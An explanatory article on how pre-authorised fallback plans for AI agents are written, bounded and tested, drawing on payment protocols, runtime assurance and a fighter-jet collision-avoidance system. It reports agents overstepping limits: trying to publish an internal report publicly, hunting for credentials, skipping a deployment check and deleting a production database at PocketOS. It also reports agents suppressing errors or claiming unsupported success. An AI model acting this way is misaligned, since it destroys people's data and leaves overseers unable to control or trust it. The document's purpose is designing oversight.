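# Pre-authorised fallback plans for AI agents: how they are written, vetted and triggered without fresh human approval

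## What is a pre-authorised fallback plan?

A pre-authorised fallback plan is an action that people approve in advance and an automatic system carries out when stated conditions arise, without asking anyone again. The practice is much older than AI, and power plants, electricity grids, airliners and armed forces all rely on versions of it. It is now relevant to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools such as a command line or a database connection. These agents can work for hours with nobody watching. If something fails and the person in charge does not respond, an agent without a fallback plan must stop, wait or improvise.

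### The parts of a plan

Suppose a company has an AI agent migrate its customer database overnight, converting every record to a new format while customers in other time zones keep placing orders. At 02:00, just before the migration starts, the agent saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the database. At 03:10 an automatic check finds orders attached to the wrong customers, and the number of bad records is rising. The agent pages the on-call engineer, who does not answer.

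Two fallbacks look reasonable. The agent could pause writes, which would keep the database readable and stop the damage from spreading, but customers could not order. Or it could restore the 02:00 snapshot, which everyone believes is good, but that would lose every order placed since then.

A plan for that night needs five parts. The trigger is the event or reading that calls for the plan, such as more than 50 mismatched records in a sample of 10,000. The gate is a further condition that must hold before the triggered plan may run. For example, the engineer must have been paged twice and given ten minutes to reply, and a second check on different records must agree with the first. The permitted action must be specific, such as "pause writes to the customer database", because "protect the data" would leave the agent to choose what to do. Limits restrict the action's duration, cost, reach and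 number of attempts, so the pause might cover only this database, happen once and last at most two hours. The fifth part returns control to a person. It specifies whom the system calls, what it hands over, and what happens if nobody has taken over when the two hours run out.

A component called the monitor has to watch for the trigger and check the gates. Ideally, it is separate from the agent, because an agent that has just botched a migration is a poor judge of whether it succeeded. The plan also has to fit within the agent's scope, meaning the goals, tools, spending, time and side effects that people have allowed it. An agent may have a password that lets it restore snapshots even though nobody has authorised it to do so.

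The design document *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a sequence with all five parts. When an outside service the agent depends on slows down or fails, the trigger is a queue delay or health reading that passes a threshold. Before the switch, a control component acts as the gate by checking that the substitute supplier satisfies current policy and the rules on where data may reside. The substitute then runs on whatever time, money and attempts the original task has left. A verifier compares the result with the success criteria, and once the options run out, the system calls a person or ends the task. Because the gate applies the policy in force at that moment, it gives some protection against drift, the growing mismatch between the circumstances in which people approved a plan and those in which it would run. The document is a reference architecture, which describes how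 such a system should work and is not evidence that one does.

The two database fallbacks differ most in how much harm a mistake would do. A mistaken pause loses some orders, and anyone can lift it. A mistaken restore may destroy records that exist nowhere else, unless the plan first saves a copy of the damaged database. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, arguing that errors do limited harm when they can be undone. By that criterion, the pause is much easier to approve in advance. It also comes closer to a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay for a stated time without serious harm. The stated time matters because a shop that can survive two hours without orders may not survive a week.

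### Four arrangements

An agent's action can stand in four different relations to human consent. They come apart most clearly when nobody answers.

| Arrangement | When a person consents | If nobody answers | The database at 03:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval | At the time, to this particular action | The action does not run | The agent asks to pause writes, and the request sits unread |
| Veto window | Nobody has to; a person may object within a fixed time | The action goes ahead | The agent announces a pause in ten minutes, and at 03:20 writes stop |
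| Standing approval | In advance, to a kind of action under stated conditions | The action runs if its conditions hold | The monitor confirms the trigger and the gates, and writes stop |
| Improvised fallback | Never | The question does not arise, because the agent asked nobody | The agent invents a repair and runs it on live data |

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, reserves fresh human approval for sensitive or irreversible steps, such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. Fresh approval is weakest when nobody answers the request. Under UPA, an unanswered request leads to termination or a hold, whichever the organisation chooses. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for policing agents' actions as they run, requires the action to wait for a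 decision and recommends denying it when time runs out. *The Agent Operating System* falls back on a safe default set in advance by policy.

Each of these affects the database. Denying the pause at 03:10 leaves a corrupted system taking orders, and terminating the agent may leave half the records in each format. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI developer Anthropic, has a similar problem when it runs with no person to ask. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software ends the process after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. That is sensible for a coding task but could be awkward in the middle of a migration. So even a design that requires fresh approval contains a fallback plan, which is whatever happens on timeout, and someone should choose it to suit the particular job.

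A veto window treats silence as approval rather than refusal. Someone must have agreed to this beforehand for the action to count as authorised, so the window itself depends on a standing approval. It is useful when a person is likely to be watching. If the engineer is asleep, it has the same effect as standing approval, except that the damage continues for ten more minutes.

A pre-authorised fallback plan is a standing approval for an AI agent to make one definite response to a specified trigger, usually a failure. Standing approvals can also cover routine work. Claude Code users, for instance, can write rules that always allow a certain kind of command. An approval is meaningful only if it is worded narrowly enough to establish what the agent may do, as a rule that lets it run code formatters does. A rule that lets it run any Python script leaves open nearly everything Python could do,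 which is why Anthropic sets such rules aside when its automated approval mode is on.

People can also write standing rules that don't decide anything in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules for an agent beforehand and chose "ask" for most of them. They then had to make those decisions while the agent was working, and they allowed many actions that went beyond their original requests. An "ask" rule still requires fresh approval, so at 03:10 it works only if the engineer answers the phone.

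### Where the levels of automation place them

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels run from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell the person. At level five, the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves, which is fresh approval. At level six, it informs the person in time to stop the action, which is a veto window. From level seven up, the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in whether and when the person is told.

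Standing approval and improvised fallback both fall in that top group because the scale grades who acts and who finds out, but not whether anybody agreed beforehand. For fallback plans, that prior agreement is what matters. Shneiderman (2020) offers a way round this problem by treating the level of automation and the level of human control as two dimensions, so that a system can be high on both. A good pre-authorised plan would be high on both, because the machine acts alone but people chose the action, conditions and limits. An improvised fallback is just as automatic, but people control almost none of it.

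Newer scales built for AI agents leave a related gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, grades agents by the role left to the user, which is, in order, operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the approver as a user whom the agent contacts only when a specified risk scenario needs approval. Failures lead to many consequential actions that the user did not specify in advance, and Feng and colleagues list how an agent should detect such actions as an open question.

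### When the agent improvises

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an incident inside the company that shows the difference. Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and the upload failed. Its fallback, to use Anthropic's word, was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated approval check blocked the attempt, and the software prompted the user for instructions. The two-sentence account omits what the report contained, so it is unclear how much harm publication would have done.

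The attempt resembled a fallback plan in many ways. The failed upload was the trigger, and the action partly served the original purpose, since the report would have ended up somewhere people could read it. But the internal drive was the right place largely because it restricted who could open the report, and the substitute dropped that restriction without anyone's approval. An approved plan for the same failure would have been to retry twice, save the file locally and tell the user.

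Under Anthropic's rule for such cases, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Improvised steps can still be good ones. Anthropic has Claude look for a safer route when the check blocks an action, and an agent that halted at every obstacle would be little use. An agent that paused writes at 03:10, with no plan telling it to, might do exactly what the engineer would have wanted. But it would be relying only on its own judgement just after its first course had failed, whereas someone has thought through an approved pause beforehand, with time to ask what else writes to the database and who needs to know.

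Agents have made that judgement badly in practice. In examples that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, one agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, and another responded to a failed pre-deployment check by retrying with a setting that skipped the check. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 issue reports about AI coding tools, confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Agents that could not complete a task often altered the environment, suppressed errors or claimed a success they could not support, when they should have halted. People file reports when something breaks, so the figures don't measure how often agents behave this way, but they do show that the failed upload was not an isolated case.

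The nearest real counterpart to the database case happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* reports that the volume held the production database, and that a single command deleted it and its recent backups in nine seconds. The agent had found an access token with far wider permissions than anyone at the company knew of. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that rental firms lost reservations and that some could find no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup until its cloud provider recovered the data. Crane's account relies heavily on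 the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. There is little doubt that the deletion happened, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to veto it.

### Why plan ahead, and why not

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that a person cannot approve each action when decisions must come faster than a competent person can review them. A dead phone line has the same effect. Planning ahead lets someone make the decision earlier, when they are awake and have time to think. People may also examine plans more closely than single permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single permission requests, though the two differ in more than timing.

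However, the approver cannot see the situation in which the plan will run. Whoever approved the restore was thinking of corruption that began with the migration. If the fault at 03:10 is in the check instead, the restore deletes an hour of good orders without fixing the fault. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, argued that the problems of both automatic and manual control depend on how predictable the process is, and a fallback plan is meant to run when prediction has already failed once.

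## How is a plan written so that a machine can carry it out?

The person who approves the database pause will be asleep at 03:10, so they can influence what happens then only through the plan. If they leave a gap in it, the software's defaults or the agent's own judgement will fill it. To run without further questions, a plan needs fields for forbidden actions, an expiry date, notification and a named owner, as well as its trigger, gates, action, limits and return of control.

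### What goes wrong without each field

Without a measurable trigger, the agent ends up judging its own work. But a numerical threshold can also fail. If the checking program crashes at 03:05, no reading passes 50 mismatched records, and the monitor does nothing while the damage spreads. The trigger therefore has to cover missing readings too.

If a plan has no gates, one faulty reading can close the shop. A second check helps only if it works differently from the first, because two checks that look up customers in the same out-of-date table will both be wrong.

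A short instruction can lead to a great deal of activity if the action is vague. *The Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent asked to "investigate the failed deployment", which may lead to file reads, new network connections, use of credentials and configuration changes. Even "pause writes to the customer database" doesn't specify whose writes. If the pause blocks only the shop's account, customers can no longer order while the migration agent continues to corrupt records. The plan therefore needs to specify which database, which accounts and which command.

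Listing forbidden actions is useful even when a plan lists the permitted ones, because agents often hold wider permissions than their instructions imply, as the PocketOS agent did. Whoever sets up the agent's account can see from a rule like "never restore a snapshot" which permission to remove. The rule also forbids the step an agent is most likely to try if the pause fails.

Limits on money, time and attempts stop a reasonable action from doing harm by repeating too often or running too long. A plan that retries without limit could switch the shop on and off all night. The plan also needs to specify what state the system should be in when a time limit expires. If the pause just ends after two hours, new orders go into a database that nobody has repaired.

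A plan needs an expiry date because the same database name may point to a different machine next month. How long the approval should last depends on how quickly the systems around it change. The plan must also state what happens to an action already under way when the approval expires. If approval for a pause expires at 06:00, the agent should not start a new pause after that, but ending one that began at 05:50 could restart the damage.

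The notification has to reach everyone who might undo the action, as well as the engineer who missed the page. Otherwise the morning staff find that the shop can't take orders, assume it is broken and switch writes back on.

If the plan has no procedure for returning control, the system may stay in the safe state for longer than that state is safe. The engineer and the monitor may also act at the same time, with the engineer repairing records while the monitor lifts the pause. The plan can avoid this with a definite handover, in which the monitor takes no further action once the engineer acknowledges the alert.

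The owner keeps the plan up to date and can withdraw it. If the owner is a group such as "the operations team", each member may assume that someone else is maintaining the plan. It can then go out of date, for example if its trigger still refers to a table that has been deleted.

### OpenAI's record of scope

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, contains a format for part of this. Before an agent takes on a long task, it and the user should agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests keeping the agreement in a semi-structured record, for instance one called ScopeOfAutonomy, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit it. The record has five fields:

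- `allowed_tools`
- `latest_time`
- `max_cost`
- `tool_constraints`
- `additional_details`, which is free text

In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant proposes flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then asks whether it may go ahead. The budget and deadline would fit directly into `max_cost` and `latest_time`, while the assumption that the traveller prefers non-stop flights would probably go into the free text.

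Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This prevents a forgotten agent from working indefinitely on old instructions. But stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so if the timer runs out during the pause, the database stays read-only. OpenAI partly addresses this by asking agents to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before they do anything irreversible, for example by making backups, doing dry runs and documenting how to reverse each step.

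An agent may not create sub-agents without explicit authorisation. If it delegates work, the sub-agents and any third parties must keep to the agent's scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop. *The Agent Operating System* has a slightly different rule, which allows the delegated scope to be narrower than the original but never wider. That seems better for a fallback plan, since a sub-agent that only counts mismatched records doesn't need permission to pause anything.

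Under the strictest rule, an agent may not leave its scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and must instead notify the user and seek approval. If nobody put the pause into the scope, an agent that follows this rule at 03:10 asks for permission, gets no reply and leaves the shop writing bad orders. Putting the pause into the scope beforehand is better than making an exception for helpful actions, because the exception would depend on the agent's own view of what is helpful. The agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public site may well have thought it was helping.

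ScopeOfAutonomy records the boundary within which an agent may work, but it has no trigger, gates or owner. It would not be enough on its own for a fallback plan, which also has to specify what happens at a particular moment.

OpenAI added the rules on scope in September 2025. The details here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to these rules, but both mention small, unspecified edits.

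### Branches, and the cases nobody listed

The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which works only if the world behaves as the planner expects. AI researchers have long studied conditional plans, which depend on what happens along the way. A conditional plan is a tree in which the agent acts at some points and, at others, makes an observation that determines which branch it follows next.

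The planner works with a belief state, which is the set of situations that the agent cannot yet tell apart. At 03:10 that set includes at least two situations, one in which the migration is corrupting orders and one in which the check is faulty. A second check separates them. If it finds nothing wrong, the monitor follows a branch that leaves the shop open and reports a suspect check. If it also finds bad records, the monitor pages the engineer, and the plan branches again on whether the engineer replies. The plan solves the problem if every branch, from every situation in the starting set, ends in an acceptable state. For the database, that might mean that no more bad orders are going in and a person knows about it.

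A plan that branches on *n* yes-or-no observations can have up to 2ⁿ branches, which is 1,024 for ten observations and more than a million for twenty. Planners can often keep the plan to a manageable size by merging branches that lead to the same action and using loops for retries.

The harder problem is that a planner can cover only the situations in its model. The pause will work if the database is reachable, the monitor's password is still valid and nobody has changed the command since the last test, but the list of such conditions is endless. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar limit in the company's own rules, comparing them with a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case it will have to cover.

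A finite plan can still cover every case if its last branch begins "in any other situation". The action in that branch may not suit the situation, so it should avoid, as far as possible, anything a person would struggle to reverse. For the database, the agent could make no further changes and keep calling people.

When several methods serve the same purpose, a ranked list is easier to write than a tree. Armed forces use PACE (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency), mainly to plan communications. A patrol might report by radio, switch to a satellite phone if the radio fails, then try a civilian mobile phone, and finally send a runner. The alternate should work nearly as well as the primary, the contingency may be slower or less convenient, and the emergency method is a last resort.

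A software plan can use the same ranking, but each step needs a condition for moving to the next, such as five minutes without an acknowledgement. The methods also need to fail independently. A paging app and a phone call both fail if the engineer's handset is out of battery. A list of actions needs more care than a list of phone numbers, because each step may do more harm than the one before, and whoever approves the first step has not necessarily accepted the fourth.

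### Buying something while the buyer is away

Online payments have produced a stricter format. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an AI agent buy things for someone who is no longer at the screen. Typical examples are buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100 and buying two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. In the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the buyer gives standing approval through mandates, which are digital records with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later tampering.

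An open mandate sets the buyer's limits before anyone knows the exact purchase. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Each can be a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, or a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay.

The documentation gives the example of buying a limited-edition gold trainer in a women's size 9. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from one named merchant, and an open payment mandate for at most $200 to the same merchant. The buyer reviews both on a trusted screen, proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, approves the mandates and then leaves. The mandates are valid for one hour, and only an agent holding the matching cryptographic key can use them.

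When the agent has filled its basket, the merchant signs a record of the items and the $199 price. The agent signs the closed mandates and submits them with the open ones. The service holding the buyer's card details checks the payment limits before releasing a payment token, and the merchant checks the items. Each returns a signed receipt or an error. In the worked example, the agent signs within 20 seconds of the buyer's approval.

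AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all these checks and bars the trusted screen from using a language model. If a verifier doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase directly.

The format works well for limits on amounts, dates, merchants and product numbers. It works less well for a request such as concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover the price but not the distance from the stage, so someone would have to list the acceptable tickets or define a new type of limit, with an algorithm for testing it. A merchant who is unsure what the buyer wants can also call the buyer back.

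Programs can also misread a price limit if they assume different units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and the trainer mandate correctly uses 20000 for $200. But a shorter example in the same documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program expecting cents might reject that value or read it as about one dollar. A program that read 20000 as dollars would multiply the buyer's limit by a hundred. A signature proves that nobody altered the number, but not that both programs read it in the same unit.

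The protocol also has to prevent the agent from buying the shoes twice. The agent may not use the same open mandate for another purchase until it receives a rejection. The agent's own software is mainly responsible for enforcing this, and payment companies may reject duplicates but don't have to. For repeated purchases, a buyer can allow, for example, one payment a month up to a total budget, and the verifier has to keep a running total. The signed records are evidence of what the buyer approved, but they don't settle who pays when something goes wrong.

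### Rules in code and rules in prose

AP2 relies on code because it assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message hijack a model. It treats every language model as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could still choose a bad pair of shoes, but it couldn't make the merchant's checking program accept a price above the limit.

OpenAI's rules are mostly prose for a model to interpret. Prose can cover qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether an action is proportionate to its purpose, but the model may misread a rule or fail to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training cannot cover every situation and models sometimes generalise in unintended ways. It presents the document as a description of intended behaviour, with monitoring and policy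 enforcement as separate layers of protection.

Suppose the test team has loaded thousands of dummy customers into the database, and the two checks count their orders as mismatched. A plan written as code would pause the shop for no reason. A model asked to pause it "if real customers' orders are being damaged" might notice the odd names and leave the shop open. But a model that can call off the pause could also reason its way to cancelling one that was needed.

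For a purchase, it is reasonable to let the model be more cautious than the code. Code sets the maximum price, and the model may decline a suspicious offer below it. If the model is wrong, the buyer only misses a purchase. For the same reason, it is reasonable for AP2 to reject anything it doesn't recognise. With a protective fallback, doing nothing may be the more harmful mistake, so code should decide whether the pause runs. The model can still add its doubts to the message to the engineer.

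Code can't restrain an agent that has a way around it, such as the access token at PocketOS. The check has to sit between the agent and the database and run before the action takes effect. *The Agent Operating System* points out that when a filter inspects only an agent's final output, the side effects may already have happened.

### The database plan in full

Here is a complete record for the migration, with invented names. All times are in UTC because the customers, the engineer and the servers may be in different time zones.

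| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Maria Olsen, head of databases |
| Approver | Daniel Reyes, head of the online shop |
| Validity | 02:00 to 06:00 on 14 October. After 06:00 no new pause may start, but one already running continues. |
| Trigger | More than 50 mismatched orders in a random sample of 10,000, or no reading for five minutes |
| Gates | A second check, using different code and different records, also finds more than 50 in 10,000. The monitor has paged the on-call engineer at the trigger and five minutes later, and nobody has acknowledged within ten minutes of the first page. |
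| Action | The monitor makes the database `customers-prod` read-only for every account, including the migration agent's. |
| If the action fails | Retry once after 30 seconds. Then block the shop's and the agent's network connections to the database, which also takes the product catalogue offline. |
| Forbidden | Restoring a snapshot, editing or deleting records, or changing any other database |
| Limits | One pause, at most two hours without orders, and at most $200 of extra computing costs |
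| After two hours | If nobody has taken over, keep the database read-only and send new orders to a separate holding queue. If the catalogue is offline, keep calling. |
| Notification | As soon as the pause starts, send the engineer, the deputy, the owner and customer support the readings, the time, the action taken and the command that reverses it. |
| Return of control | Try the paging app, the engineer's phone, the deputy's phone and the building's night desk, which can wake the owner. Allow five minutes for each, then start again. The first person to acknowledge takes control, and the monitor takes no further action. |
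| Any other situation | Change nothing further and keep calling. |

That night, the trigger fires at 03:10 and the second check confirms it. The monitor pages the engineer immediately and again at 03:15, then stops writes at 03:20. If nobody answers the pages, customers can order again through the holding queue from 05:20, and the damaged database remains untouched.

Reyes can also use the record to work out the risks he is accepting. If the shop takes 30 orders a minute, waiting ten minutes for the engineer exposes 300 more orders to corruption, while a mistaken two-hour pause could turn away 3,600. A shorter wait would protect more orders from a real fault but give the engineer less time to prevent an unnecessary pause.

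Some of the plan's assumptions don't appear in any field. The pause will stop the migration partway, so the shop must be able to read records in both the old and new formats. The holding queue must have room for the orders and must work without writing to the database it is meant to protect.

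## How is a plan checked before it is approved?

The database plan has two faults that could let the damage continue all night. Daniel Reyes could read the plan in two minutes and approve it, but he is unlikely to find either fault by reading. In a proper review, the team lists the hazards, checks whether the fallback can reach a safe state from every situation that may trigger it, and rehearses the plan with faults introduced deliberately. Someone independent then reviews the results, and the team records its assumptions.

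### Listing the hazards

A fallback can fail to run when people need it, run when nobody needs it, start too late or end too soon. Asking how each could happen exposes a fault in the plan's gates. The trigger covers missing readings, but the gate still requires a second check to find more than 50 bad records. If a network fault cuts both checks off from the database but leaves the migration agent connected, the gate never opens, and the agent keeps writing to the database while the monitor keeps calling people. The gate should also open when the second check returns nothing for five minutes, although Reyes would have to accept that a network fault alone could close the shop.

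Some actions are safe in general but dangerous at particular moments. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate "interlock" monitor for such cases, for example to stop a robot from making a sudden evasive move while it is physically connected to another machine. Similarly, if an agent pauses database writes after a customer's card is charged but before the order is recorded, the customer pays but receives nothing.

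Reviewers can also identify hazards from past accidents. The US Air Force has a system that takes over a fighter jet about to hit the ground. NASA's test director, Mark Skoog, said in a National Guard report that its testers worked from the mishap history of fighter aircraft. AI agents have a much shorter accident record, but a reviewer of the database plan could start with the PocketOS deletion and ask which field in the plan would have prevented it.

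### Starting while the fallback can still work

Control engineers have a well-developed method, called runtime assurance, for deciding when a fallback must start. A safety mechanism sits between a machine and a controller that nobody can fully verify. The mechanism passes on the controller's commands unless they would make the system unsafe, in which case it changes or replaces them.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A complex controller does the normal work, a simple backup controller only keeps the system safe, and a decision module switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that, in the standard version, engineers certify the decision module and the backup in advance. They don't have to certify the complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot.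 They can also replace it without repeating the certification, which would be useful for a company that changes its AI model every few months.

The proof depends on a distinction between states that are allowed and states that are recoverable. A car is in an allowed state as long as it hasn't hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid doing so. If the brakes can slow the car by *a* metres per second every second and the wall is *d* metres away, the highest recoverable speed is

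v = √(2ad)

With *a* = 8 and *d* = 25, that is 20 metres per second. At 21, the car is still in an allowed state, but it can no longer brake in time.

The recoverable states form a set *S*, and if the backup takes over while the system is in *S*, it must keep the system there from then on. The decision module takes each command from the complex controller and predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is in *S*, the module lets the command through. If not, the backup acts instead. Either way, the system is still in *S* at the next step, so it never leaves, provided that it started there and the predictions are right. Weaker brakes make *S* smaller, so anyone who changes the fallback has to recalculate the trigger.

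Real monitors check the system at intervals, and its state can change between checks. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly shrink the recoverable region by a margin to allow for this. They calculate the margin from the state's maximum rate of change and the time between checks.

The same reasoning gives the trigger for an AI agent that spends money. Suppose an agent is renting computers at $100 a minute and has a limit of $5,000. The monitor takes one minute to notice that spending has passed the trigger, and shutting the computers down takes another four. For a limit *L*, a spending rate *r*, a detection time *d* and a stopping time *s*, the trigger *T* must satisfy

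T ≤ L − r(d + s) = 5,000 − 100 × (1 + 4) = 4,500

With the trigger at $4,500, the monitor detects the breach when spending reaches $4,600, and the last computer stops at $5,000. The agent would spend $5,400 if the trigger were set at $4,900, even though that figure looks cautious.

The calculation has to use the highest rate the agent can reach, even if it usually spends less. If the agent could rent three times as many computers, the trigger would have to be $3,500. Late billing data can make the limit impossible to guarantee. If the figures arrive an hour late, detection and stopping take 64 minutes, and the agent can spend $6,400 in that time. No trigger is then low enough, so the company needs a faster meter or a lower cap on the spending rate.

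The plan must also specify when the normal controller regains control. If it regains control as soon as the system looks safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" design that avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. The database pause is latched because it lasts until a person takes over.

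The backup doesn't always need its own proof of safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the system always keeps a complete escape route that has passed the check. If the backup proposes one that fails, the system follows the last route that passed. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks provably avoided collisions even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof still depends on an accurate prediction of where each route leads.

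### A fallback that takes over from the pilot

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to an aircraft with a person at the controls. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb without waiting for the student's consent.

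Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path a recovery would take if it began now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, that when the path comes too close to the ground, the system first warns the pilot, then rolls and climbs automatically if the pilot does nothing, and finally returns control. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off beforehand, so Auto GCAS combines a standing approval with a very short veto window.

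The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, ranked three requirements from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order determines what the system does in doubtful cases. Auto GCAS doesn't act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Inaction is a reasonable default for Auto GCAS because a pilot is usually awake to fly the aircraft. Nobody is awake to take over the database at 03:10, so its plan should be readier to act when data is missing.

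"Do not interfere" also limits how early the system may act. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a recovery that starts too soon would spoil a legitimate manoeuvre. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore has to trigger within that window. Even false alarms that did no direct harm could lead pilots to stop using the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

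Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure in development tests that ended in 2010. Skoog said it was 98% effective at preventing crashes. Both figures could be right if every recovery worked once it had started, but the system would not start one before a few crashes.

Auto GCAS is designed to stop pilots from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military release. The number of confirmed saves has grown since the Air Force fielded the system in 2014. After a save in July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that 12 F-16s and three F-22s had been saved.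 FAASTeam's *1 Sec to Live* (2025), a notice from the US aviation regulator's safety programme, still lists 12 F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

Counting an event as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. In 2016, the instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had pulled the aircraft up until they watched the cockpit recording. According to Asia Times, the Air Force Safety Center can take up to three months to review a possible save. This review makes the count fairly trustworthy, but the count doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent or unnecessary climbs.

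### Rehearsing with faults

A rehearsal in which everything works shows little about a plan meant for failures, so the team has to cause some. For the database plan, it would run the migration on a copy of the system and inject faults like these:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Kill the checking program | The trigger fires after five minutes without a reading |
| Revoke the monitor's database password | The pause fails twice, and the monitor blocks the network connections |
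| Switch off the engineer's and deputy's phones | The calls reach the night desk, which wakes the owner |
| Acknowledge the page just as the pause starts | One person has control, and the monitor takes no further action |
| Load dummy customers that both checks misread | The shop pauses needlessly, and the team measures how long reopening takes |
| Fill the holding queue | The shop stops taking orders, and the database stays untouched |

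The rehearsal could also reveal the plan's other fault. In some database systems, a read-only setting applies only to connections opened after the change. The migration agent connected at 02:00, so it would keep writing. The monitor would still report a successful pause, so it would never move on to blocking the network. To fix this, the plan has to close existing connections and then attempt a test write, which should fail.

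The safe state lasts only until the queue is full. At 30 orders a minute, a queue with room for 10,000 orders fills in about five and a half hours. If the queue opens at 05:20, someone has to take over before 10:53.

A series of clean rehearsals puts a limit on how often the plan is likely to fail. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

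(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, so a plan that passes all of them could still fail once in a hundred emergencies. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. With only 30 clean runs, it is about 10%.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the team runs the same script 300 times on the same copy of the database, it learns little more than it would from one run. In the Auto GCAS tests, counting all 1,670 recoveries as independent trials gives a bound on the failure rate of about 0.2%. But recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft and a pilot, and counting only the 103 flights gives a bound of about 3%.

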